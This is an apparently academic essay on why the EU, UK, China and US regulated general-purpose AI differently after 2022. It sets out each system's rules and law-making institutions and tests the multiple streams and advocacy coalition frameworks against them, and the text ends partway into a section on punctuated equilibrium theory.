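# Explaining AI governance outcomes across presidential, parliamentary and EU systems

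## What is there to explain?

AI governance is the laws, official guidance and public bodies through which governments try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Until late 2022 it was mostly soft law: national strategies, voluntary guidelines and statements of principle that no court enforces. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, dates the turning point to the end of 2022, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) came into wide use and governments began to write binding rules.

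The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and the United States all faced that change at about the same time but responded very differently. Political scientists have several general theories of why governments act when they do, but they developed most of them by studying the United States, particularly Congress. AI is a good test of how well those theories apply to other governments, because the triggering event was the same for all four.

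### A model without a single purpose

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A familiar example is the large language model, the kind behind chatbots. One company may turn it into a homework tutor, another into a tool for summarising medical records, and a third into software that ranks job applicants. The term "general-purpose AI model" comes from the EU. British documents use "frontier AI" for the most capable of these models, and Chinese rules cover "generative AI services", the public-facing products built on them.

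The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, sorting AI systems by use. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes four tiers of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), with stricter duties at each step up. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission still describes the law as rules for "specific uses of AI". The Act bans some uses, including social scoring, and treats software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit as high-risk.

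A rule of this kind works only if someone can say what the system is for. The seller of a CV-sorting program can do that, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot, because its customers decide the use later. Those customers usually cannot see how the developer trained or tested the model. If the rule puts all the duties on the seller of the final product, they fall on the company that knows least about the model. If it makes the developer responsible for every use that anybody might find, every such model becomes high-risk, even one used for harmless tasks.

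Sorting by use was difficult even for ordinary systems. Al-Maamari cites a study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe. The institute classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not place the remaining 40%.

One option is to regulate the technology itself, regardless of how people use it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* puts China's 2023 rules on generative AI and President Biden's executive order of the same year in this category. The EU adopted a hybrid law that regulates uses but also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models.

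### What was in force in December 2026

In the table, a rule is enforceable if a public body can penalise a company for breaking it or order the company to change what it does. The United States has two rows because its federal government and its states have taken different approaches.

| System | Instrument | Who made it | Whom it binds | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, a law that applies directly in all member states, with a chapter on general-purpose models | The Commission proposed it; the European Parliament and the Council adopted it | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they have their seat | Yes, by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
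| UK | Policy papers and government testing of models; no AI statute | Ministers | No AI developer as such; general law and sector rules still apply | No; a clause on AI is before Parliament |
| China | Interim Measures for Generative AI Services (2023), labelling rules (2025), amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Groups of central government departments; for the Cybersecurity Law, the national legislature | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Yes, by the internet regulator and local authorities |
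| US, federal | Executive order of December 2025 and a policy framework of March 2026; no general AI statute | The president | Federal agencies | Not against developers |
| US, California | State law SB 53 on large AI developers | State legislature and governor | Developers of the largest models | Yes, by the state's attorney general |

The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI oversight enters the stage of real enforcement"; 高, 2026) goes through the new powers article by article: the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first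 formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

The rules on high-risk uses, which were central to the 2021 proposal, do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside products that the EU already regulates. The EU can therefore now fine developers of general-purpose models, which the original proposal did not cover, before it can enforce the high-risk duties on systems such as CV sorters.

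In 2023 the UK published a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" that contained no binding requirements. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority oversees its use in banking, and the medicines regulator oversees its use in medical devices. The government also runs an AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament. No law obliges developers to submit models to the institute, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December that no law should, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

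The nearest thing to a binding British rule on AI is an amendment on AI-related security incidents, which ministers tabled to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The bill was still moving between the two Houses of Parliament in late November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gave 7 December as the date of its next stage in the Lords.

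Legal power and technical capacity do not go together here. The Commission's model evaluation unit has legal powers but had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The British institute has nearly three times as many specialists but depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

The fullest account of China and the federal United States is Sun (2026), *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. It runs to April 2026, so those rows rest on older evidence than the EU and British ones. In China, seven departments jointly issued the generative AI measures. Al-Maamari notes that providers must keep generated content in line with "Core Socialist Values". Local regulators have acted against services that companies launched without the required filing. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026,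 brought AI into a national law for the first time.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, but nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the attorney general to challenge them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating model development. Federal law alone gives an incomplete picture of US AI rules, since developers in California are also subject to state law.

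### How the four systems make law

In a presidential system, voters choose the head of government and the legislature separately, and neither can dismiss the other over an ordinary disagreement. A US federal bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, in practice 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate on most subjects, and the president's signature. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree to a change, and the American system has many. A president who cannot get a bill through Congress can issue an executive order, which directs federal agencies within the powers that existing laws give them. An order is quick to issue and just as quick for the next president to revoke.

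In a parliamentary system such as the British one, voters elect only the legislature, and whoever commands a majority there governs. Ministers draft nearly all the bills that become law and control most of the parliamentary timetable. The unelected second chamber, the House of Lords, can amend bills and can delay most of them for about a year, but not block them permanently. A government with a secure majority therefore faces few obstacles from outside its own party.

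The EU fits neither description. The Commission has a near monopoly on proposing laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers must then agree on the same text, usually in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the three institutions. The AI Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to lighten the burden on business, took this route. The Council and the Parliament adopted their positions in March 2026. Sun records that both restored obligations the Commission had wanted to drop and added a ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented.

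In China, the Communist Party leads every branch of government and no other party can compete for office. Under the party, formal law-making has several levels. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues regulations, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, often titled "measures" or "provisions". Most of China's AI rules are departmental rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, could issue the generative AI measures with six other departments and without a vote in the legislature.

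### Party discipline, delegated rule-making and executive dominance

These descriptions leave out much of what determines whether a rule appears, and three other features of government account for a good deal of it.

Party discipline is the degree to which members of a legislature vote as their party leadership asks. In July 2024 the new Labour government in Britain suspended seven of its own MPs from the parliamentary party because they had voted with the opposition to scrap a limit on child-related benefits. Leaders in the US Congress have much weaker sanctions. In 2025 a Republican budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and the Senate, with a Republican majority, removed it by 99 votes to 1. (A count that lopsided may mean that the leadership had already given up.)

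In delegated rule-making, a legislature passes a law in outline and leaves someone else to write the details. Britain's Road Traffic Act, for example, lets a minister make regulations that require motorcyclists to wear helmets, and the regulations define what counts as a helmet. In the UK such rules are called secondary legislation. The EU has delegated acts, which the Commission uses to supplement or amend the less essential parts of a law, and implementing acts, which it uses to set uniform conditions for applying one. Ministers intend to fill in the British AI amendment with secondary legislation after consulting industry. Much of what an AI law means in practice can therefore depend on people who never voted on it.

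Executive dominance means that the executive controls the agenda, drafting and adoption of rules, with little independent check by a legislature. In England in March 2020, for example, the health secretary signed regulations that closed shops and confined people to their homes. They took effect the same day, and the House of Commons voted on them weeks later.

In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) similarly complains that the government introduced the AI amendment to the cyber bill at the last substantive stage, with perhaps one day for anyone to examine it. In China, the same departments routinely draft, adopt and enforce the rules. Executive dominance in Britain rests on party discipline, because a government dominates Parliament only as long as its own MPs support it. In China it does not depend on winning votes in a legislature,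 and this difference matters for the theories.

### Labels and theories

Most comparisons of AI regulation sort countries by style. Sun starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's classification of the United States as market-driven, the EU as rights-based and China as state-led. Al-Maamari similarly describes the EU as structured, the United States as decentralised, the UK as flexible and China as centralised. These labels are useful shorthand, and Sun finds that each regime continued to broadly fit Bradford's types into early 2026.

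This typology is a weak explanation because the main evidence that the EU is "rights-based" is the laws it has passed, which are what need explaining. Sun also reports Wenlong Li's criticism that the types obscure disputes among domestic interests and the gap between legal texts and their enforcement.

The second part of Sun's survey tries to explain the differences by values, the make-up of each technology industry and governing institutions. The argument about values is circular. Sun cites the White House's opposition to a new federal AI regulator as evidence of an American preference for limited government, then uses that preference to explain the opposition.

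A defender of national styles can reasonably reply that some values were on record long before anyone regulated AI, such as those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which dates from 2000. This avoids the circularity, but the Charter cannot explain why the Commission's 2021 proposal left out general-purpose models and the final Act in 2024 included them, because the Charter did not change between those years.

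A policy process theory is a general account of how issues reach the agenda, how governments choose among options, and why policy changes or stays the same. It has to fill in the steps that a label leaves out: who pressed for the rule, whose consent it needed, and why it passed that year and not three years earlier. It should also be possible to prove wrong. If deadlock comes from having too many veto players, for example, it should be unlikely in Britain, where a majority government faces few of them. Yet Britain has no AI law. The theory can still hold if ministers never wanted one, but then someone has to explain why they didn't.

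Institutions are the obvious explanation for why four systems responded so differently to the same shock, but they don't easily explain why governments later changed course. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report the computing power they used to train the largest models. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, using the same kind of instrument under the same constitution. The EU institutions that adopted the AI Act in 2024 had postponed its high-risk rules by the summer of 2026. British ministers went from an approach with no binding requirements to asking Parliament for powers over AI security, while still refusing a general law. Institutions can determine which options a government has, but to explain why it changed course when it did, a theory needs something else that changed in the meantime, such as an election, an accident, or new people in charge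 of the subject.

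## How does the multiple streams framework explain new rules?

The multiple streams framework is a theory of why governments change policy when they do. The American political scientist John Kingdon set it out in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of US federal health and transport policy. He asked why officials take up some subjects and ignore others that may be as serious, and why they consider only a few of the possible remedies. He argued that problems, remedies and political conditions each change for their own reasons, like three separate streams. A large policy change becomes likely when somebody joins the three during a short period he called a policy window.

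The multiple streams framework has spread far beyond the study of US federal policy. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles between 2014 and 2022 that applied it, covering 66 countries.

### Solutions looking for problems

Kingdon thought that the textbook steps of policymaking (noticing a problem, working out the options and picking the best one) could happen in any order and that the solution often came first. He adapted the idea from the "garbage can model" of how organisations make decisions, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. Zahariadis (2016) explains in *Delphic oracles* that in this model people attach a solution to a problem largely because both happen to be around at the same time. Privatisation, for example, may start as a remedy for a shortage of public money and end up as a way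 to encourage entrepreneurship.

Kingdon assumed that policymakers have very little time for each subject and often do not know early on which policy they want. People also join and leave a decision while it is under way, and few understand the whole process. Above all, policymakers face ambiguity, meaning that they can understand the same situation in several ways. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide*, distinguish ambiguity from uncertainty, which more information can reduce. For example, testing can reduce uncertainty about how often an AI model gives usable instructions for making a weapon, but policymakers could still see AI as mainly a matter of national security, consumer protection or economic growth.

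Anyone who can change how a minister sees a subject can change which remedies look sensible. In *From policy theory to application*, a guide to doing case studies with the framework, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis give the example of cuts to unemployment benefits. A social democratic government would normally oppose them, but might agree if persuaded that they would reduce unemployment.

### The three streams

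The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to do something about. Policymakers learn of them mainly from indicators such as the crime rate, feedback on existing policies, and focusing events, which are sudden and vivid occurrences such as disasters. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that a change in an indicator attracts more attention than its level. People pay little attention to unemployment that has stood at 10% for years, but they notice a jump from 6% to 10%. Even a disaster may not hold attention for long, and Kingdon thought that it usually had to reinforce an existing worry to do so.

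The policy stream contains the proposals that civil servants, academics, legislative staff and interest-group analysts pass around among themselves. Kingdon called it a "primeval soup", in which ideas combine, change and mostly die out. Advocates spend years giving talks, circulating papers and drafting bills to get other specialists used to an idea, a process he called softening up. An idea is more likely to survive if it meets five criteria:

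- It is technically feasible. A licence for training large AI models, for instance, would need some way to detect unlicensed training.
- It fits the values of the specialists in the field.
- Its expected cost is tolerable.
- The public, or the part of it that cares, is likely to accept it.
- Elected politicians have a reasonable chance of being receptive to it.

Softening up is slow, while attention can fade within weeks. If a government starts looking for a solution only after a disaster, the public has often lost interest by the time it finds one. Kingdon also noticed that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution exists.

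The politics stream consists of the balance among interest groups, changes of government or key officials, and the "national mood". Kingdon used "mood" to mean what politicians believe the public thinks, which may differ from the polls. In a study of German labour-market reform, Reimut Zohlnhöfer used politicians' memoirs to show that the main actors had misjudged the national mood.

### Windows, entrepreneurs and coupling

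A window can open in the problem stream, for example after an accident, or in the politics stream, for example after an election. Some windows open on a schedule, as with budgets and most elections, and others open without warning. A new idea in the policy stream does not open a window on its own.

Policy entrepreneurs, who may work inside or outside government, use the window to promote a favourite proposal in which they have invested time, energy, reputation or money. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave. When a window opens, they have to convince policymakers that the proposal solves a current problem and suits the political conditions, a process called coupling. Persistence, negotiating skill and access to decision-makers all help.

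London's congestion charge shows how the parts of the framework fit together. Central London had long had a traffic problem, and British experts had discussed charging drivers since the 1960s. In 2000 Ken Livingstone became London's first elected mayor, a post with the power to introduce a charge. He introduced it in 2003 and staked his re-election on its success.

Geoff Dudley, who studied the same case, argued that Livingstone was active in all three streams because he held political office, helped to define the problem and promoted the solution. That is hard to reconcile with the framework's assumption that the streams flow independently. Herweg and her co-authors reply in *Travelling Far and Wide* that independence is only a conceptual device, and that the streams need only flow as if they were independent. This protects the framework from such cases, but it also means that evidence that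 the streams depend on each other no longer counts against it.

### What Kingdon took from Washington

Kingdon's three streams roughly match a division of labour in American government. A president can draw attention to a problem but can seldom supply a detailed solution and get it through Congress, while specialists with a solution often struggle to get attention. Because members of Congress do not have to follow their party leaders, a policy entrepreneur can look for supporters one by one. The agenda is also fairly open, since members can introduce their own bills and attach pet proposals to bills that are already moving.

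Very little of this holds in Britain, where ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so a backbench MP with a good idea usually has to persuade one of them. Cairney and Zahariadis observe that the framework seems, on the surface, to suit the EU, where many institutions share power, better than it suits Britain. In his earlier work on privatisation, Zahariadis dealt with the poorer fit by reducing the politics stream to one indicator, the ideology of the governing party.

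Kingdon also assumed that most solutions come from inside the country, but smaller states often import theirs from the EU, international organisations or the United States.

The framework is also limited in every country because Kingdon's book is mainly about agenda-setting, the stage at which a subject gets serious attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate step, at which a government formally chooses one idea over its competitors. Many ideas get onto the agenda but fail to be adopted. For example, the moratorium on state AI laws got into the 2025 budget bill but not through the Senate.

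### Parties and a second coupling

*Straightening the three streams* (Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer, 2015) adapts the framework to parliamentary systems by placing parties in two of the streams. A party's policy specialists belong to the policy stream, where they help develop proposals and then promote them inside the party. The party's leaders belong to the politics stream, where they focus on getting policies adopted.

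The three scholars also linked leaders' choices to elections. As Cairney and Zahariadis summarise the argument, leaders prefer proposals that are popular, that deal with subjects on which voters already trust the party, and that will not provoke a campaign by a powerful interest group. They take on an unpopular proposal mainly when the problem itself threatens their re-election. Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany, for example, had promised to cut unemployment to a specific number but took up the problem only half a year before the next election.

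They also added a second coupling, for the decision stage. The first coupling succeeds when a *political* entrepreneur adopts the proposal. This is someone in an elected leadership position, such as the responsible minister, who is willing to build a majority for it. (The policy entrepreneur who developed the proposal may be the same person.) That success opens a decision window, during which the political entrepreneur tries to collect the necessary votes. *Travelling Far and Wide*, by Herweg and her co-authors, describes three main tools for this. A package deal combines the proposal with something that opponents want, a concession weakens it, and manipulation includes framing it to look more attractive.

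Zohlnhöfer, Herweg and Huß then asked how formal institutions affect this second stage. As Zahariadis describes their answer, the problem and the solution still matter, but the main question is whether the entrepreneur can get a majority, and institutions determine how large that majority must be and who belongs to it. In a British-type system, a proposal that the majority party supports should pass quickly and with little compromise. Where a second chamber or a separately elected president must also agree, parties matter less and individual entrepreneurs must bargain more.

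However, Harald Sætren concluded that a policy entrepreneur made the difference in Norway, even though it has fewer institutional obstacles than the United States. He examined three attempts to move central government agencies out of the capital, of which only one succeeded. The entrepreneur was the minister responsible for that attempt, an outsider in his own party who acted against its wishes. The minister skipped the usual expert commission, had a small group in his ministry draft the plan, and spread the agencies across regions so that enough members of parliament would benefit. Because he still had to satisfy several different interests in parliament, the case is weaker evidence about governments with a secure majority of their own.

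### Who can play, and how

Institutions other than parties and parliamentary majorities also matter. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, collected case studies from Europe, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas to examine how institutions affect each part of the framework. They separate formal rules, such as constitutions and electoral systems, from informal ones, such as traditions and long-established policies.

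Formal rules help determine whose definition of a problem prevails. People in the executive have the advantage where power is concentrated and few bodies can block a decision, but small groups can compete with them where power is divided. Formal rules also influence where experts work. In France, many academic specialists work in or around state-funded bodies such as the CNRS, the national research centre, while American specialists are spread across a more independent field.

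Other rules determine whose consent matters. Doctors have had more influence over health insurance in Switzerland than in France, because in Switzerland they could block legislation. In Norway, a policy entrepreneur working on a sensitive subject usually needs to be close to the cabinet, but American campaigners for school choice could achieve a lot locally.

Institutions also affect how long a window has to stay open. J. Blankenau, who compared the fate of national health insurance in Canada and the United States, argued that a country with more veto points needs a longer window, because each extra body that can block a proposal means more compromises to negotiate. A British government can therefore use a short window, while a US president may need one that lasts for years and may lose it at the next congressional election.

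Bolukbasi and Yıldırım use the attempt to repeal Obamacare to show how an informal rule can matter. In the early years of Trump's first presidency, Republicans had a repeal proposal ready and controlled both houses of Congress. They failed, which Bolukbasi and Yıldırım attribute to the law's popularity. The existing policy had itself created a national mood against repeal.

Informal rules are harder to use as explanations than formal ones. A researcher can read in a constitution how many chambers must approve a bill, but usually has to infer a "tradition" from past behaviour. Evidence of a British tradition of light regulation therefore has to come from other policy fields or earlier decades, or the explanation becomes circular, like the argument from national values.

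### Adapting the framework to the EU

In the EU it is often unclear which institution is responsible for a subject, and Robert Ackrill and Adrian Kay made this institutional ambiguity central to their version of the framework. Their main case is the 2005 reform of EU sugar subsidies. The Commission's agriculture department was responsible for sugar policy. When the EU lost a World Trade Organization case about sugar, the trade department gained influence over it, and agriculture officials came under pressure to reform a policy they might otherwise have left alone.

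Kingdon observed that success in one field can open a window in another, which he called a spillover. His spillovers depend on an entrepreneur who carries a winning coalition from one subject to the next. In the sugar case, the overlap between two departments was enough to force a decision. Ackrill and Kay call this an endogenous spillover because it arises inside the institutions. It could plausibly happen with AI, which touches product safety, data protection and copyright, each handled by different officials.

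In a later article, *Ambiguity, multiple streams, and EU policy*, Ackrill, Kay and Zahariadis reviewed the studies that had adapted the framework to EU decision-making and identified policy entrepreneurs and policy windows as the parts that needed more work. Nicole Herweg changed the framework more drastically in her study of EU gas market laws. Zahariadis reports that she dropped the idea of a European mood, gave the Commission a larger role and treated politicians' nationality as more important than their party. She also allowed the European Council, where heads of government meet, to open policy windows. She kept only technical feasibility as a test of whether policy ideas survive, because the specialists involved are too diverse to share values.

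Sabine Saurugger and Fabien Terpan compared two periods of EU economic policy in the 2000s. They found that wider windows were more likely to produce legally binding measures, and that entrepreneurs were more successful when they agreed on a single message.

These changes make the framework more realistic but also harder to test. Herweg and Zahariadis reviewed studies of EU policy in 2018 and found that each defined the politics stream differently. A researcher who can define it by nationality or party, or by the Commission's priorities or the Council's, has a good chance of finding some version that was favourable when a law passed.

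### The charge that it explains only after the event

Paul Sabatier, who developed the rival advocacy coalition framework, raised a more general form of this objection in 2007. He complained that the multiple streams framework had no explicit hypotheses and that its loose structure made it difficult to prove wrong. Critics usually direct this objection at the idea of windows. A researcher who starts from a new law and works backwards will always find some event that came shortly before it. If the researcher then calls that event a window, the theory will fit every case without explaining any. Cairney and Zahariadis report the complaint that windows appear like a *deus ex machina*, the god lowered onto the stage in ancient drama to resolve the plot.

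The framework's defenders have responded with explicit hypotheses. In their guide to case studies, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis reduce the theory to one central claim, that the agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, all three streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. They then explain what a researcher has to show for each part.

For the problem stream, the researcher has to show that policymakers thought they had to act, not just that a situation was bad. Interviews or speeches from the time are better evidence of this than later recollections. For the politics stream, the researcher has to name the minister or influential legislator who was willing to seek a majority. For the policy stream, the researcher has to show that at least one proposal met the criteria for survival. Researchers can identify entrepreneurs by what they did. One study of US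 climate rules compared how many speeches on climate change Lisa Jackson, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, and her predecessor had given.

Their most important advice is to study windows that opened without producing change. Zahariadis did this for the privatisation of British Rail, which came in 1993. He examined six windows between 1974 and 1992, four of them political, and compared the failed couplings with the successful ones. He found that the entrepreneur's position and strategy mattered a great deal. Another study traced the failure of President Nixon's proposed national sales tax, which would have paid for schools, to the politics stream. Cases like these test the theory much better than laws that passed, because the researcher has to say which element was missing and find evidence that it was.

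This answers Sabatier in principle, but most research has not followed the advice. DeLeo and his co-authors found 3,459 articles that cited Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, and fewer than one in ten applied it. DeLeo and Chow (2024) note in *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures* that many scholars study only one or two of the streams. They used statistics to measure the effect of all three on state legislatures' agendas, and qualitative methods to study windows, coupling and entrepreneurs. Coupling remains the least developed part of the framework. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge that most studies treat it as a black box, although it is supposed to produce the change.

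The central claim is also hard to test because it is about what makes change "more likely". No single case can refute such a claim, and four political systems are far too few to estimate probabilities. Researchers can still check whether events within each case happened in the order the theory requires.

### Five statements to test

The hypotheses and repairs lead to five statements about AI rules that evidence could contradict.

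| Short name | Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Window | A government takes up a new rule soon after a change that observers can date, such as an accident, a policy failure or an election | The rule rises on the agenda although nothing of this kind has happened |
| Ready solution | Experts were already discussing the main provisions before the window opened | Officials devise the main provisions only after the window opens |
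| Sponsor | A ready proposal reaches the agenda when a persistent person with access to decision-makers promotes it during the window | It gets there without such a person, or well-placed sponsors repeatedly fail although the streams are ready |
| Secure majority | Once its window opens, a bill that ministers put forward passes quickly and with little change if their party has a secure majority | The bill stalls, or ministers drop it or give up its main provisions, although the majority remains |
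| Many consents | Where several independent bodies must agree, a proposal needs a longer window and passes only after concessions or package deals | It passes quickly and almost unchanged |

The secure-majority statement covers only bills that ministers put forward, so Britain's lack of an AI law does not by itself count against it. If no minister seriously wanted such a law, the window and sponsor statements apply instead. A defender of the framework could also claim that no window opened. To rule out that defence, a researcher has to list the possible windows before looking at the results. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the change of government in July 2024 would both qualify.

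The multiple streams framework needs different wording for China, because ministers there do not depend on winning votes. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer suggest that in an autocracy the leader's approval becomes the main condition a proposal must meet.

The statement that a solution must be ready is probably the most demanding for AI, since the technology changes faster than specialists can win acceptance for a proposal. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) argues that governments sometimes act without a ready solution, because a focusing event has opened a window while the facts are still highly uncertain. They then fall back on an improvised remedy or a general rule of thumb such as the precautionary principle. This amendment is realistic, but it makes the framework easier to defend, because a rule now fits whether or not its content existed beforehand. It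 is therefore still worth checking in each case where the content came from. For the EU's late addition of duties on general-purpose models, the question is whether it came from specialists' earlier work or from negotiators who had to find an answer quickly.

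## What do the other main theories predict?

The multiple streams framework explains policy change by what people do during a short window. Of the three other main theories, one explains it by alliances that last for decades, one by the limits on what a government can attend to, and one by the number of people who can block a change. They often make different predictions about the same type of government.

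### Alliances held together by beliefs

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988. They designed it for subjects where people dispute both the goals and the technical facts, and most of their early cases came from American energy and environmental policy. They argued that policy in such fields is a long contest between coalitions of people who share beliefs and coordinate their efforts. A coalition may include legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists. The framework is still widely used, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects eleven new case studies from around the world.

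The contest takes place in a policy subsystem, made up of the people who regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as water in California. Sabatier and Christopher Weible advise researchers to draw the subsystem's boundary by looking at institutions, in their chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007). Car pollution in the United States counted as a subsystem separate from other air pollution because it had its own title in the Clean Air Act, its own units in the federal and Californian agencies, and its own lobbyists and researchers. General-purpose AI has begun to meet this test in the EU, where it has a chapter of the AI Act and an office in the Commission.

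Sabatier and Weible sort beliefs into three layers:

- Deep core beliefs are general convictions, for example about liberty and equality or about how far to trust markets. People acquire them mostly in childhood and seldom change them.
- Policy core beliefs apply such convictions to a whole subsystem. In AI policy, one example would be the view that governments should check the most powerful models before companies release them.
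- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how much computing power makes a model "powerful". They change most easily.

Shared policy core beliefs hold a coalition together. Around Lake Tahoe, people disagreed for years about whether to develop the land or preserve it, but they might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe. People's general beliefs also do not always match their views on a particular policy. Many American conservatives prefer market solutions in general but accept strict rules on water pollution because they can see that the market fails there.

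New evidence rarely changes an opponent's mind, because people interpret it through their existing beliefs. They also remember defeats better than victories, so they see the other side as more powerful and malicious than it is. Sabatier called this the "devil shift".

### Four ways for policy to change

In the original version of the framework, policy could change in two ways. Coalitions could learn from experience and research, which mostly altered secondary beliefs. Major change required a shock from outside the subsystem, such as an economic crisis, a swing in public opinion, a new governing majority or a decision in a neighbouring field. Sabatier and Weible added two more routes in 2007. One is a shock inside the subsystem, such as a disaster that discredits the existing policy. The other is a negotiated agreement, which coalitions may reach when both find stalemate worse than compromise.

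In the advocacy coalition framework, constitutions are among the factors that hardly change within a decade, and they determine how much agreement a major policy change needs. European and Canadian critics complained that the framework assumed politics as open as America's, where almost any organised group can get a hearing somewhere. Sabatier and Weible responded by adding "coalition opportunity structures", which describe how a political system helps or hinders coalitions. They also tried to cover authoritarian governments.

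Sabatier also proposed in 1988 that a policy will not change significantly while the coalition that defends it remains "in power". That phrase is vague where power is divided. *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023) makes it more precise by proposing that a coalition can protect the existing policy as long as it controls one veto player. On this reading, opponents of a US federal AI law need only keep control of the Senate, but opponents of a British one need to win over the governing party.

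Researchers can nearly always find a shock in hindsight, just as they can a policy window, and the two additional routes made this problem worse. It is easier to test the framework by looking at which coalitions existed, what they believed and whether they stayed together.

### A ten-year theory for a younger field

Sabatier and Weible meant the framework to explain change over a decade or more, and a decade will not have passed since the release of ChatGPT until late 2032. Besides the shortage of data, a more basic problem is that coalitions in a new field may not have formed yet. Garic and Leifeld (2025), in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, note that a new subsystem can take up to ten years to mature.

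In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) identify a new subsystem by three signs: the issue has only just reached the agenda, governments have made no rules or only a first one, and it is unclear which authority is responsible. They surveyed organisations involved in three such issues in Switzerland: gas fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, food waste, and antibiotic resistance. They grouped the organisations twice, once by their policy core beliefs and once by the measures they supported.

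The organisations grouped differently by core beliefs than by the measures they supported. In the fracking case, six left-wing and green organisations differed from the rest on core beliefs, while four others, all opposed to a ban, differed from the rest on measures. Cooperation did not follow beliefs closely either. The organisations that favoured restrictions reported 36% of the possible links to the four opponents of a ban, but only 30% among themselves. The surveys were small, with 22 organisations in the fracking case, and came from one country known for compromise, so the general pattern matters more than the exact figures.

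Garic and Leifeld followed a new subsystem over time. They coded statements in three British newspapers about how to respond to COVID-19, first in March 2020 and again in October and November. At first most organisations were searching for solutions and often agreed with each other across party lines, while a few industries defended their own interests at the edges. The large group then split over which solutions worked best, and the fragments finally merged into two opposing coalitions. All this took about eight months, so coalitions can evidently form much faster than in ten years when a problem is urgent and in the news every day. (Newspapers tend to play up conflict, which may make the split look sharper than it was.)

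A defender of the framework could reply that AI policy is not really new, because lobbyists, officials and campaigners had been fighting over data protection, copyright and product safety for decades. Ingold and her colleagues expect old coalitions to carry over when an existing subsystem absorbs a new issue, and looser "coalitions of convenience" to form when the issue becomes its own subsystem. A researcher can check which happened by comparing the alliances over general-purpose models with those in earlier disputes.

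### Long quiet and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced punctuated equilibrium theory in 1993, after studying the history of American policy on subjects such as nuclear power and pesticides. They found that policy hardly changed for long periods and changed radically in short bursts.

During the quiet periods, a policy monopoly often controls the subject. This small group of officials, experts and businesses makes the decisions and shares a favourable view of its work. American nuclear power had one in the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, a single congressional committee oversaw it, and the press mostly described nuclear power as clean and modern.

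Opponents had little hope of persuading these people, so they took their case to the courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress. Baumgartner and Jones use the term "venue" for a place where someone can make a binding decision on an issue. As the argument moved to new venues, the image of nuclear power worsened, which drew in still more venues. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and after 1978 American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Campaigners in the EU have an especially wide choice of venues, since they can move an issue from one institution to another or between Brussels and the national capitals.

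Baumgartner and Jones later extended the argument from single subjects to government as a whole. Policymakers can pay attention to only a few problems at a time, and it is hard to justify changing policy on the others. But a neglected problem may keep growing, and when policymakers finally turn to it, they have to make up for all the small adjustments they missed.

### Why friction produces earthquakes

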